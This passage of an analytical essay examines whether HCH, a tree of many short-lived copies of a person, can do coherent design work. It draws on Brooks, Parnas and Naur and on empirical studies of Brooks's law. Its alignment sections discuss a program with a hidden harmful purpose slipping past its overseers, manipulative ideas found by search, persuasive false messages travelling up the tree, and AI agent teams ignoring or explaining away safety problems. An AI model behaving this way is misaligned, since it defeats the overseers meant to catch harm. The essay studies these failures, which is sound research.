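Running the scheme with real people would weaken the root further. A person waiting for an answer can keep thinking, which breaks the time limit. Ought therefore prefers to bring in a new worker after each sub-question. The new worker sees the notes so far but has none of the earlier worker's unwritten thoughts. The root is then a series of people who share a page of notes, and no single person in it could be Brooks's architect.

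### A lending system in fifteen minutes

Suppose that a town library wants a lending system, and that the root is one person with 15 minutes and a budget of 1,000 calls. (The example is invented, and its root is fairly competent.) The root spends the first four minutes writing three principles:

1. A loan consists of one copy of a book, one member and one due date.
2. Members can predict what the system will do from what they see on their own loan page.
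3. When two members want the same book, the one who asked first gets it first.

The root takes another three minutes to write four sub-questions, each ending with "in keeping with" and the principles in square brackets. It expects reservations to be the hardest part and allows 300 calls for them. It allows 200 for renewals and 150 each for borrowing and late returns, and keeps 200 in reserve.

The node that receives the question about reservations sees the pointer #1 in place of the principles, opens it and reads them in half a minute. It then asks three questions, about how members join a queue, how they learn that a book has arrived and how long the desk holds it. Each question includes the same pointer, so nodes further down read exactly what the root wrote.

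Every branch sends back a short summary and a pointer to its full rules.

| Sub-question | Summary that comes back |
|---|---|
| How do members borrow a book? | They scan their card and the book, and the loan page shows a due date three weeks away. |
| How do renewals work? | On its due date, every loan renews itself for three weeks, up to four times. |
| How do reservations work? | The member joins a queue. The first in line sees a promised date, which is the earliest due date of any copy. |
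| What happens when a book is late? | There is no fine, but the member can't borrow anything else until the book is back. |

The root reads these in four minutes and notices that the second and third answers conflict. If a member reserves a book that is due on 12 May, the system promises it for that day, but on 12 May the loan renews automatically until 2 June. Both branches followed the principles as they understood them, but one took "the one who asked first" to mean the person who already has the book, and the other took it to mean the first person in the queue.

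The root spends two minutes on follow-up messages. It asks the renewals node what would go wrong if loans stopped renewing once somebody was waiting. The node replies that nothing would, as long as the borrower's loan page shows that somebody is waiting. The root also asks the reservations node what happens if somebody reserves a book the day after a renewal. That person sees a date almost three weeks away, but the date is correct.

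In the last two minutes, the root adds a fourth principle, that a due date is a promise to the borrower and to anyone waiting, so it never moves earlier and moves later only if nobody is waiting. This is architecture in Brooks's sense because it determines what members see but not how the computer stores a date. The root's answer consists of four principles and pointers to four sets of rules that the root has never opened.

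Some work remains. The label #1 still leads to the old list of three principles, and every branch wrote its rules from that list. The root can give one more node the new list and pointers to all four branches, and ask it to have them revise their rules. (One of Ought's extensions, which keeps finished work open to revision, would spread such changes automatically.)

The root was also lucky that both summaries mentioned the due date, which is how it caught the conflict. If the reservations branch had written only that members see "a promised date", the root would probably have missed it. A more careful root would use its reserve of 200 calls on nodes that compare the full rules of the four branches two at a time (six pairs in all), looking for situations where the two sets of rules conflict.

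### Choosing a division before understanding the problem

The root's four questions follow a loan from the day a member borrows the book to the day it comes back late. This is division by steps, which Parnas advised against. He reported that small-scale experiments suggested most programmers would choose it for his index. The difficult decision in the library, when a due date may move, affected at least three of the four branches. Under Parnas's rule, one node would have been responsible for that decision, and the others would only have asked it when a copy was due back. The conflict would then have arisen inside one branch, where a single node could have seen both sides.

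This is easy to say once the conflict has happened. To choose the better division at the start, the root would have had to know that due dates would cause trouble, and people mostly learn such things by trying to design a lending system. Ought acknowledges that although a node can pass most of its work down the tree, it still has to choose what to pass down, and a bad choice can affect the whole result. HCH adds a further risk because every node is the same person. If Hugh tends to divide problems into steps, so will all of his copies.

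A bad division is also hard to notice. Each branch can return a sensible answer to the question it received, and the only sign of a problem may be that disputes about the same subject keep coming back to the root. By then the root has used up much of its time.

The natural reply is that the tree can also work on how to divide the problem. In an example from Ought, a node must work out how many dimes would fill a bathtub. It asks for a few ways to approach the task, receives a pointer to a list of five, and asks for each to be applied. The library's root could likewise ask for five ways to divide the lending system, have the tree complete all five designs, and compare the results. That takes about five times as many calls, which is no obstacle in ideal HCH. Parnas's rule suggests that the root would do even better to ask first which decisions about lending are hardest or most likely to change.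 Many nodes can add to a list of those decisions without knowing what the others have written.

The root can also restart the tree with a fresh node that receives the original question and a note about what went wrong. Ought describes such a chain of workers, each leaving notes for the next, and the notes have to be short enough to write and read in the time available. Over forty attempts, the chain could accumulate a lot of knowledge about lending if each lesson fits in a note, though Naur's examples suggest that some lessons won't.

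All of this helps only if the root can tell a good design from a bad one without reading either. Summaries are a poor basis for that judgement. The node that summarises a complete design may itself have read only summaries, and five competent summaries will mostly list features. A design is incoherent when its parts fit together badly, and summaries of the individual parts can easily omit that.

A cleverer root would ask for trials instead of descriptions. Brooks wanted every project to have independent testers to stand in for the customer and look for flaws. The root could describe a situation, such as a member wanting to keep a book that somebody else has reserved, and ask what each of the five designs would do and how many rules the member must know to predict the outcome. If one design requires two rules and another requires seven, the root has learned something about their conceptual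 complexity. It could order a hundred trials and read only the totals, and other nodes could check any single trial.

The root then no longer has to judge a whole design from a summary, but somebody has to think of the right trials. A clash like the one over due dates will show up in the first trial that involves both a renewal and a reservation. Trials are worse at exposing a design that gives a reasonable answer in every situation but follows a different convention each time, because no single trial looks wrong. To find that inconsistency, a node has to compare many trials and know which similarities users would expect.

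Hugh knows this about a lending library because he has borrowed books. He would need a designer's experience to know it about an operating system, and Brooks wanted the senior architect to have designed at least two earlier systems. HCH can copy such a person if one exists, but nobody has that experience with a kind of system that has never been built.

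## The view that the tree can work without an architect

Some defenders of HCH think the root doesn't need experience with the kind of system it has to design. In their view, the tree as a whole can understand something that no single node understands, so it could produce a coherent operating system even if the root had never designed one and had read only a page about this one. The root would work for a short time, like every other node, and the tree would have no architect.

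### Three million years, one day at a time

The boldest estimate of what such a tree could do is Christiano's guess that cousin_it's tree, with ten levels and ten questions per node, could get from no calculus to roughly general relativity if the nodes could use pointers. Its three million years of thought are one day for each of

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = (10¹⁰ − 1)/9 ≈ 1.11 billion

nodes. Leibniz published his calculus in 1684, and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. To fit three million years of thought into that period, about 13,000 people would have to think full time from beginning to end. The tree has plenty of labour.

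A node can also ask its ten questions one after another and put a pointer to the first answer into the second question, so later branches can build on earlier ones. The branches are then like a very long line of scholars who each live for a day, and their progress depends on how much of the earlier work each can learn in that day. cousin_it's objection applies here, because a day is too short to become fluent in calculus, and general relativity is far harder.

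One way round the objection is for nobody to become fluent. Suppose a node that has never seen calculus must differentiate x² sin x, which means finding how fast it changes as x changes. The node asks how to differentiate a product and learns that the derivative of uv is u′v + uv′, where u′ and v′ are the derivatives of u and v. It then asks two other nodes to differentiate x² and sin x. They look in a table that earlier nodes have compiled and reply with 2x and cos x. The first node puts the pieces together as

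2x sin x + x² cos x

which is correct, although nobody involved could explain what a derivative is for.

Christiano defended this kind of division in the discussion under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). He argued that people can easily distribute anything they can write down formally, and that intuition mainly helps them reach the same results faster than the formal rules would. In his view, even a scientific hypothesis could be stated as "whatever satisfies both A and B", with one person responsible for A and another for B.

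Inventing calculus is much harder than using it, because somebody has to think of the product rule before anyone can look it up. Christiano suggested replacing sudden insight with a search in which some nodes propose a great many ideas and others evaluate them. He recognized that a powerful search might find an idea that fools the evaluators instead of a good one. He also accepted that some skills may exist only in a trained person's brain and work only when that person has the whole problem in mind. The tree would have to develop such skills from scratch.

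It isn't clear how short the shifts can be. Christiano asked a sceptical commenter whether 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist thinking for a year. The commenter thought they probably could, since each might need only a day or two to learn the earlier results. But the commenter doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless they became "human transistors" who carry out steps without understanding them. The nodes that differentiated x² sin x were already close to being human transistors. If catching up takes a day or two, the people in cousin_it's tree have no time left for new work.

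Alex Zhu, who wrote a guide to Christiano's approach, gave a more general reason for optimism. He argued that every difficult insight comes from a chain of smaller and easier ones, and estimated that a person with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in two billion years of reflection. Three more levels would give cousin_it's tree that much time. But one person reflecting for that long can keep an understanding that took decades to form, while a node has to pass on whatever it can in writing by the end of the day.

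### Revising the answers and inspecting the record

Ought's taxonomy describes two devices that could replace some of the work of an overseer who understands everything. They are called persistence and reflection.

A node works on a page called its workspace, which ordinarily closes once the node has answered. With persistence, every workspace stays open. The tree begins with an empty answer, and each worker sees one workspace and either makes a small improvement or passes. If the answer in a workspace changes, the workspace that asked the question becomes "stale", meaning another worker has to look at it again. If a worker rewords a sub-question, the workspace answering it becomes stale too.

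In the library example, the root had four minutes to notice that automatic renewals broke the promise to the next borrower. With persistence, a hundred other workers could look at the same page if the first one missed the conflict. Once somebody wrote that a due date is a promise and added this to the sub-questions, all the branches would become stale and other workers would revise them. The outcome would no longer depend on how alert one person was for 15 minutes.

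Each worker sees only one workspace, so a program has to choose which workspace needs attention most. Ought thought that cycling through all the workspaces might be enough in theory, but that in practice the choice could greatly affect how much work the scheme needs. Mistakes also accumulate. If one worker in a million makes a serious error, a tree of 1.11 billion workers will contain about 1,100 such errors. Ought suspected that persistence would help to correct errors but left open exactly how.

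Even without errors, repeated improvement can stop too early. Suppose one branch of the library system writes May 12 as 5/12 and another writes it as 12/5. Neither page is wrong on its own, and the summaries sent to the page above don't mention the format. So every worker passes, and members who move between the two parts misread their due dates.

Reflection is meant for failures like this one, where each step looks fine to the person who takes it. A worker can give a command that turns the whole tree of workspaces into data, and then start new nodes to examine it. The data can also include the workspaces above, so a node that has to report a length could look up what the length is for and choose the most useful unit without asking.

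An inspector of the library system could request every place where it shows a date, and the two formats would be obvious. The inspector needs to think of dates but doesn't need to know how the system works. A big enough tree might not need anyone to think of dates. A design with 1,000 rules has 499,500 pairs of rules, and the nodes of cousin_it's tree could compare every pair and examine all 166 million groups of three. Examining the groups of four, of which there are about 41 billion, would take a tree with two more levels.

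Such checks work if comparing a few rules on one page is enough to reveal the fault. That wouldn't have been enough in Naur's compiler example, because group B's patches could spoil the compiler's structure without contradicting any rule.

Ought acknowledged that a large computation will be hard to reason about if no worker sees more than a small part of it, probably for the same reasons that any complex problem is hard to solve in small pieces. A tree that was good at inspecting itself could use that ability to repair its other failures, but it may not become good at inspecting itself until somebody has repaired those failures.

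### Whether companies are a fair comparison

Many doubts about HCH come from experience with human organisations. Byrnes and Wentworth both argued from workplaces they had known, and Wentworth called the scheme "the infinite bureaucracy". Some people who replied to Wentworth's post thought the comparison with human organisations was misleading.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI alignment, pointed to two differences between companies and HCH. Employees have their own interests, whereas the copies of one person in HCH want the same things. Employees also cost money, so companies have to limit how many they use, whereas ideal HCH has unlimited free labour. Dai argued that economists explain the inefficiency of organisations by people's differing interests, and that most of the inefficiency in their models would disappear if everyone shared a goal. He also asked whether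 coordination would still be scarce if one could easily add more coordinators. Dai was sceptical of HCH, but he didn't think Wentworth had explained why it would have the same problems as companies.

Wentworth replied that if extra coordinators helped much, companies would already spend a large share of their budgets on them, and most don't. He noticed a gap in this argument, because managers do the hiring and may not want rivals.

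Wentworth had a better reply on shared interests. Any group has to work out whose contributions made the result better or worse, a problem known as credit assignment. Economists usually treat it as a matter of incentives, because people exaggerate their own part. Wentworth thinks lack of information matters at least as much. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where hardly anybody tried to take undue credit, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

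Another commenter supported him with a story about a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates often spent hours a week negotiating what each was allowed to do. They then agreed that anyone could do anything if they estimated the infection risk they had taken and paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance. They trusted each other to be honest, so they didn't need the price to discourage cheating. The price saved so much negotiation because it let each of them see how bad their plans would be for the others.

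Dai answered that it doesn't matter if a tree with unlimited labour is slow to find such things out. He still wanted to know why shared goals and unlimited labour together wouldn't be enough.

In a separate discussion of HCH, Wentworth argued that some work can't be delegated. A person who can't tell an expert from an impressive fraud probably can't tell who would be good at spotting the fraud. A defender of HCH proposed that the root pass its question on unchanged to something like a scientific community inside the tree, with rival teams, critics, and more than 99% of the effort spent on checking. Wentworth objected that somebody must know what to check. If the tree fails to ask an important question that the root hasn't thought of, the root can watch the tree work without noticing the omission. This is a serious problem for a root that has only one day to oversee the tree, but a human expert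 can also overlook the same question for a whole career.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was more hopeful than Wentworth, although he had correctly predicted that Ought's relay experiment would go badly. He thought that identical agents would have less politics than a normal workforce. They also need to work out a protocol, an agreed way of working together, only once. A company has to teach its methods to every new employee, but every copy of an agent that has learned a protocol already knows it. Shah's third point was size. After 100 rounds of Christiano's training scheme, with two sub-questions per agent, the final system approximates a bureaucracy of

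2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

agents, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. He later added that governments and the public impose rules on large organisations that small teams can ignore, and that this presumably wouldn't happen to HCH.

Wentworth accepted the point about protocols and said that, if so much depends on the protocol, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people now. A protocol does reduce the time needed for briefing. Hugh could spend a year practising how to divide designs by Parnas's rule before the tree starts, so no node would have to use any of its day to learn the method. But he can't learn in advance what a particular design will need, which took Naur's programmers years to learn.

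He rejected the argument from size. In his experience bureaucracies get worse as they grow, and he thought anyone who expects this to reverse at some enormous size should give a reason. Shah agreed that size helps only if a small group of copies with 15 minutes each does at least slightly better than one copy, and a larger group does better than a small one. He could imagine a group of his own copies doing far better than one copy once they had time to develop a protocol. Wentworth thought a group of his copies would do fine, mainly because they wouldn't end up using very many of themselves, and that a small team of them would do far better than he could alone. He expected most of them to politely refuse if somebody put them into an HCH tree. He also suspected that most people think an organisation of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are wrong.

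A large tree also brings a danger that a small team mostly avoids. Wentworth imagines a node far down the tree that ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, followed by an argument. If the argument is persuasive, the node above passes it on, and so does the next. In a tree with a billion nodes, even rare kinds of message turn up often, and the ones that reach the root are those that readers along the way found most persuasive, whether or not they are true. This can happen even if every node is honestly doing its best.

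Using the same person throughout the tree makes the danger worse. Suppose a false argument convinces one person in ten. A message from the bottom of cousin_it's tree has to pass nine people, counting the root, and if they judge independently, the argument will convince all nine only one time in a billion. But if all nine are Hugh, and the argument exploits a weakness in how Hugh thinks, it may convince them all. One commenter noted that the tree needn't use the same person at every level and could use a carefully chosen team in place of Hugh. That would probably catch more false arguments, but it would give up some of the shared interests and lack of politics that Dai and Shah were counting on.

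### Good intentions without understanding

Wentworth's example shows how a tree of honest people can mislead its root. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had raised a more basic objection in 2018. Christiano hoped to combine many copies of an agent that wants to help people into a more capable system that still wants to help them. He would then train a new agent to imitate that system, and repeat the process. Yudkowsky didn't see how combining the copies would preserve their good intentions.

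He explained this with the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and people outside receive fluent replies. Searle used it to argue that following the rules isn't the same as understanding Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. But then the person has no control over the replies. If a reply orders a meal, the person can't change the order to something they like.

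When Yudkowsky asked what a large group of agents would look like in practice, Christiano described people who live for a single day, pass around the phone numbers of others, and have no idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing and perhaps not unfair.

Christiano had challenged him to name something such a system couldn't do, and Yudkowsky chose the invention of Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. Training a network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to reduce its errors. It helps to know how the slope of the error changes from place to place. The Hessian is a table with this information for every pair of parameters, so for a network with a million parameters it has 10¹² entries. Hessian-free optimisation avoids writing out the table H.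 It needs only the effect of H on a chosen direction v, which it can estimate by measuring the slope at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ [∇f(θ + εv) − ∇f(θ)] / ε

Here f is the error, θ stands for the current parameters, ε is a small number, and ∇f is the slope of the error in each direction.

Yudkowsky wanted an example with no everyday metaphor. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he knew of no image that would let somebody without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in an engineering design. Even if one existed, such a person would be very unlikely to think of it. He then supposed that each agent starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening, when its time is up, and asked how any number of these agents could invent the method.

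The only way Yudkowsky could see for the tree to work was for the agents to carry out, step by step, a computation that none of them understood. He compared them to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer. Any intelligence would then be in the computation, and the agents' good character would not affect it. He allowed that the agents might be free to break the rules whenever they thought it right, but argued that this wouldn't help, because people who don't understand Hessian-free optimisation can't tell whether somebody is using it for good or evil.

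Christiano replied that a system turns against people only when something in it is searching for results that harm them. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't search for such results, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing that search, and repeat, rather than rely on good parts to make a good whole. He agreed with Yudkowsky that well-meaning agents can carry out a harmful search without knowing it, and that his scheme would fail if they did. He thought they disagreed about how well people can divide up thinking, and he hoped to settle that by experiment.

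If Christiano is right, people need to understand how the tree arrived at the finished plan, but nobody has to understand the plan itself. An accountant who has checked each addition can likewise trust the total without any sense of its size. But Christiano's suggestion of replacing insight with search makes it harder to trust a plan this way, because a search for ideas that satisfy evaluators may find ideas that manipulate them. He argued that the tree could break a suspicious idea into parts and examine what it was doing. This again assumes that people can divide the examination into small pieces.

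In the same discussion, Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to divide tasks like inventing Hessian-free optimisation without becoming human transistors. He expected good demonstrations within one to two years. When somebody asked two years later, he didn't think any had appeared. He reported reasonable progress on physics questions that he considered easier than Yudkowsky's example, but said it was much slower than he had hoped.

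### Coherence and oversight

A design can be coherent and still do something that nobody wants. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, somebody asks for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily run the program on a thousand scrambled cubes and count how many it solves, but it is much harder for them to establish that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Trials like those in the library example can expose rules that clash, but are much less likely to expose a hidden purpose, because nobody knows what to look for.

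Christiano plans to address this problem with an overseer that is more capable than the system it checks and has access to that system's reasoning. The overseer is built from many copies, so once again the tree has to understand something that no single node understands. In *Towards formalizing universality* he asks whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works although people fundamentally can't understand it. He believes the safety of his approach largely depends on whether HCH can be better informed than any simpler computation it has to judge. A hard case is an AI that proves theorems in the style of Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who reached many correct formulas by intuition. The tree would have to work out why the AI's guesses are so often right, and one commenter pointed out that this could take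 far more effort than making the guesses.

Some evidence from AI systems suggests that good parts can form a worse whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and Matthews, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of them and found that teams could behave less safely. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to check for failures of the whole system, and more likely to ignore problems, explain them away or treat them as somebody else's job. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but having the agents criticise one another's work or talk in a group chat did not. This counts against a tree with no architect, since such a tree relies heavily on mutual criticism. It also gives some hope for a root that can do little more than write a page of principles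 and appoint a node to enforce them. But an agent can take responsibility for a hazard only if it can recognise it, and Yudkowsky's agents would be responsible for a method they couldn't understand.

The architect of an HCH tree therefore has two jobs. One is coherence, making sure that the parts of the design follow the same ideas. The other is oversight, making sure that the design does what the person asking wanted and nothing harmful. Brooks wrote mostly about coherence. In a company, managers, customers and regulators share the oversight, often for years after the product comes out. In HCH, the root and any nodes it appoints have to do it before the answer leaves the tree.

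Coherence and oversight require different knowledge. To keep the design coherent, the root may need to know only what users see, and Parnas's modules help by hiding the rest. But what they hide may matter most for oversight. Users of the Rubik's Cube program see a solved cube, while the phone signals are in the implementation, which Brooks told his architects to leave to others.

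## Whether adding programmers delays software projects

Brooks argues for having one architect partly because many people are hard to coordinate, and his law is his best-known claim about that difficulty. Since 1975, others have tested the law with simulations, company records and the editing histories of open-source programs. Few of them studied the situation the law describes, a late project that gets more staff.

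### Brooks's example, and an exercise he left to the reader

Brooks gave the example of three people who have a 12-man-month job due in four months and take two months to finish the first month's work. He described four choices for their manager. If only the first part was harder than expected, adding two people should be enough to meet the deadline. If every part will take twice as long as planned, 18 man-months remain, and the manager needs six more people. The manager can also cut features or set a later date, which Brooks said should be a generous one. He observed that if nobody cuts features on purpose, late projects tend to lose them anyway through hasty design and incomplete testing.

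Adding two people still saves time after a month of training, so Brooks's conclusion that the job ends no sooner depends on the time lost to redividing the work and testing for longer. Even without that loss, the manager would have had to add four people instead of two to meet the original date, because finishing the last seven man-months of work in the fourth month would take seven people.

The same reasoning works for any project. Let L be the number of months the original team would need to finish alone. If k newcomers were useful at once, they would contribute kL man-months in that time. But if training takes t months and occupies m of the original team, then k + m people each lose t months. Adding people therefore delays the project only if the extra work of redividing and testing comes to more than

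kL − (k + m)t

man-months. In Brooks's example, where the original three need another three months and one of them does the training, this is 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3. If the original team had needed less than a month and a half to finish, the result would have been negative, and the newcomers would have delayed the project even without any extra work.

Brooks left the case with six newcomers as an exercise for the reader, but he had no doubt that the larger team would finish later and deliver a poorer product. The original three would need another six months, finishing at the end of the eighth month. Without extra work, nine people would finish at the end of the fifth, even if the original three spent a month only training the newcomers. The extra work would have to exceed 6 × 6 − 9 × 1 = 27 man-months to delay the project, which is more than the 24 that the whole job takes. Under Brooks's own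 assumption about training, it is therefore better to add people when a project is very late and to leave the team alone when it is nearly finished, but a manager often can't tell which is the case.

### Simulations, and a project that doubled its staff

By 1995 Brooks could compare his view with other people's numbers. The largest set came from Barry Boehm, an American software engineer who had studied 63 projects, mostly in aerospace. Boehm found that the cheapest schedule for a project, in months, is about

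2.5 × ∛(man-months)

so a job of 1,000 man-months should take about 25 months, with 40 people on average. Costs rise steeply if a manager plans to finish sooner, and hardly any project succeeded in less than three-quarters of the cheapest time, however many people worked on it. For Brooks's job of 12 man-months the formula gives 5.7 months, and three-quarters of that is 4.3. His four-month plan was therefore too short before anything went wrong, although a formula based mostly on aerospace software may not suit such a small job.

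Boehm's finding is about how many people to plan for. In a 1991 book that Brooks considered the best treatment of his law, Abdel-Hamid and Madnick simulated what happens when people join partway through a project. In their model of a medium-sized project, newcomers learn gradually, and training and communication take up other people's time. They concluded that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but doesn't always make it later. Newcomers slow the work at first and need weeks to make up the loss, so adding them early is much safer.

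Stutzke built a simpler model and got a similar result. He compared it with a real project that had fallen behind schedule halfway through, doubled its staff and still met its original date. His model includes the time that experienced people spend as mentors but not the cost of extra communication, which he thought was minor. He also advised managers to have people who join late follow the team's existing process and not try to improve it. *Teaching Theorizing in Software Engineering Research* (2024) mentions another simulation, in which Hsia and colleagues found that in every project, a manager can still meet the deadline by adding enough people before a certain point.

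Brooks objected that neither Stutzke nor Abdel-Hamid and Madnick had included the work of redividing the job, which he had often found difficult. The omission is serious because, in his own example, adding people would have made the project finish sooner if not for that work. But he accepted that their studies usefully qualified his law. He stood by his original sentence as "the best zeroth-order approximation to the truth", a rule of thumb to stop managers from adding people without thinking.

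Stutzke's project is still a counterexample to the law as Brooks first worded it. It is only one project, though, and a simulation can't establish how often real managers add people early enough.

### Later than what?

In *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999), the software author Steve McConnell writes that he often preached Brooks's law but no longer believes it. He describes a typical project scheduled for 12 months. In month 9 the developers think they are three-quarters done and warn the manager not to add anybody. In month 11 the manager adds two people anyway and moves the deadline to month 14. The program comes out in month 16 with far fewer features than planned, and the developers blame the manager for breaking Brooks's law.

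McConnell questioned the month 14 date used to judge the project late, because it was a guess and people in the industry guessed badly. He cited a Standish Group survey in which the average business system overran its schedule by 120 per cent. At that rate a 12-month project takes more than 26 months, and finishing in month 16 is very good. Nobody can know when the three-quarters-finished project would have finished without the two newcomers.

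This is a good argument against the experience on which the law rests, because managers who added people and finished late can't tell whether the additions caused the delay. It applies equally to managers who think the additions helped.

McConnell also thought that the law applies only to the last phase of a project, and that most managers don't know when they have reached it. In his experience, most projects seem 90 per cent complete for the last half of their schedule. A team that expects to be three weeks late sees no point in hiring, and then takes six more months, which would have been long enough for newcomers to become useful. If a project keeps good records of its progress, the manager can see when it is too late to add people. Such projects also tend to have better designs and documentation, so newcomers have less to learn and the work is easier to divide.

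McConnell thinks that, in the formula kL − (k + m)t, L is usually larger than managers believe and t is smaller than Brooks assumed. He found it absurd that three people could do enough work in two months for a newcomer to need a month of training. If training took a week instead, Brooks's two newcomers would delay the project only if they caused more than 2 × 3 − 3 × ¼ = 5.25 man-months of extra work, which seems a lot when only nine man-months of work remain. However, McConnell gave no measurements of training time. The answer probably depends on what work the newcomers are given, since a programmer can fix simple faults long before having what Naur called the theory of the program.

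Bertrand Meyer, an emeritus professor of software engineering at ETH Zurich, criticized Brooks's law more harshly in Communications of the ACM, describing it as a definition of bad management and McConnell's article as its definitive refutation. He wanted to replace it with the Shortest Possible Schedule theorem, which is an empirical rule despite its name. It holds that spending more can shorten a project by up to 25 per cent from its best schedule, but never by more. If a project needs three developers for a year, more people could bring it down to nine months, but 36 developers couldn't finish it in one.

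This rule goes back to Boehm's work, which Brooks cited as strong support for his own view four years before McConnell's article. Brooks emphasised that no amount of staff can shorten the schedule by more than a quarter, while Meyer emphasised that extra staff can shorten it by that much. Boehm's limit concerns the planned size of a team, so neither point settles whether adding people late helps. Good management shortens training and makes the work easier to divide, but a newcomer to a well-run project still has to learn what it is about.

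### What large teams cost

QSM, a company that sells tools for estimating software projects, compared large-team projects in its database with the industry average and found that overall they did not take notably longer. Large teams finished small projects somewhat faster, but this advantage disappeared once the program reached 100,000 lines.

Large teams did much worse on quality and cost. Their programs had more defects than average, and they cost about three times the average at 50,000 lines and almost eight times at a million lines. Wages are most of the cost of software, so a project that costs eight times as much and takes equally long must use roughly eight times as much labour.

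QSM has a commercial interest in persuading managers to estimate more carefully. The comparison also can't show that team size caused the extra cost, because managers may have given the largest teams to the most difficult projects. QSM suspected that some of the managers had no good choices. Still, the result agrees with Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's conclusion that adding people raises a project's cost even when it doesn't delay the work.

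### Opposite answers from GitHub

Open-source projects provide much more data, because sites such as GitHub record every change. Developers submit changes in batches called commits, each marked with the author's name and the date, so researchers can count how many people worked on a program in any week and how much they did. Two groups with links to ETH Zurich tried this and reached opposite conclusions.

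Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They cut each project's history into windows of five days and compared the number of active developers, c, with the output, R. On average they found

R ∝ c^(4/3)

so twice as many developers produced 2^(4/3) ≈ 2.5 times as much, and each of them did about 26 per cent more. For the Apache web server the exponent was about 1.5.

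They suggested that one commit can lead to others, for example when somebody notices a fault in it and fixes it. They also pointed out that a few people make a very large share of all contributions, and that a larger group is more likely to include one of them. Output can then grow faster than the group even if its members don't make each other more productive. For Apache, however, their formula for this effect predicts an exponent of only about 1.1.

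Release schedules could also produce this pattern without the extra people causing the extra effort. If more developers are active just before a release and each does more, busy weeks will have both more people and more output per person. Sornette and colleagues acknowledged another weakness, that the projects they studied were successful ones from a much larger number.

In 2016 Ingo Scholtes and colleagues studied 58 projects and found that in every one, output per person fell as the team grew. They measured output over seven-day windows, as the number of characters a developer would have to change to turn the old text into the new. But they counted everyone who had contributed in the last 295 days as a team member. Someone who fixed two typos in January would still be on the team in October, even in the version of their analysis that left out people with only one commit. Sornette's group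 would have counted that person only in the weeks when the corrections came in.

### Choosing projects more carefully

In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) tried to find out why studies like these disagreed. They weren't neutral, because Scholtes was one of them, but they chose their data carefully. They started with a list of more than 125 million GitHub projects and removed those with a single developer, fewer than 50 commits or less than 100 days of history. They also removed copies of other projects and things that weren't software, such as "clocks" that record a new commit every second. These filters left 1.4 per cent of the list.

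Most of the remaining projects were tiny, so a random sample would have contained hardly any large teams. Gote and colleagues therefore divided the projects that were still active into ten groups by team size, from 2–4 people up to 872–1,711, and drew 28 from each. Further checks left 201 projects, with more than 100,000 developers and three million commits.

They then cut each project's history into windows of 42 weeks, because a developer who has been away for that long has less than a 10 per cent chance of returning. For each window they counted everybody who contributed code and measured output per person in eight ways. These included the number of commits, lines and functions, and "Halstead effort", a formula based on how many symbols the code contains and how varied they are. Simplifying the code also counted as work, so a developer who merged two functions into one got credit even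 though the program became shorter.

The eight measures agreed well, so the choice between measuring output in characters and in commits probably doesn't explain why the earlier studies disagreed. On all eight, output per person fell as teams grew. The figures imply that a team twice as large produced 13 to 21 per cent less per person. When Gote and colleagues compared teams with similar patterns of collaboration, the loss was 22 to 30 per cent.

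These losses are far too small to confirm Brooks's law. Even if each person produces 30 per cent less, a team twice as large produces 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as much in total. That is a small gain for twice as many people, but the project still moves faster, at least once the newcomers have learned the work. Adding programmers delays a project only if it reduces the team's total output between their arrival and the finish.

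Team size also explained less than 15 per cent of the variation in productivity. Among small teams, output per person varied by a factor of up to 10,000. Adding patterns of collaboration to the analysis raised the explained share to almost half on most measures.

### How a loss can look like a gain

Gote and colleagues attributed the conflicting results mainly to how other researchers had chosen projects. Developers who edited code by many colleagues tended to be more productive, and larger teams had more such developers. In a mixed sample, this can hide the effect of team size.

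An invented example shows how. In projects with little collaboration, teams of four produce 10 units per person and teams of eight produce 8. In projects with much collaboration, teams of eight produce 14 and teams of sixteen produce 11. Doubling the team lowers output per person in both kinds of project. But a researcher who compares the teams of four with the teams of sixteen sees an increase from 10 to 11, and may conclude that people work better in larger teams. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Gote and colleagues thought it especially likely to mislead researchers whose samples are mostly small projects, as most GitHub samples are unless researchers correct for this.

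In their reply to Scholtes, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), Maillart and Sornette had also blamed the choice of projects. They argued that output per person rises with team size only up to about 30 to 50 developers, but Scholtes's group had deliberately picked projects with more than 50.

In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) tested this explanation by applying each group's method to the other group's projects. The table gives the number of projects in which output per person rose with team size. Its last two rows give the counts after Gut and Goldman corrected a problem they had found in each method.

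| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Scholtes's | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Sornette's, keeping weak results | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
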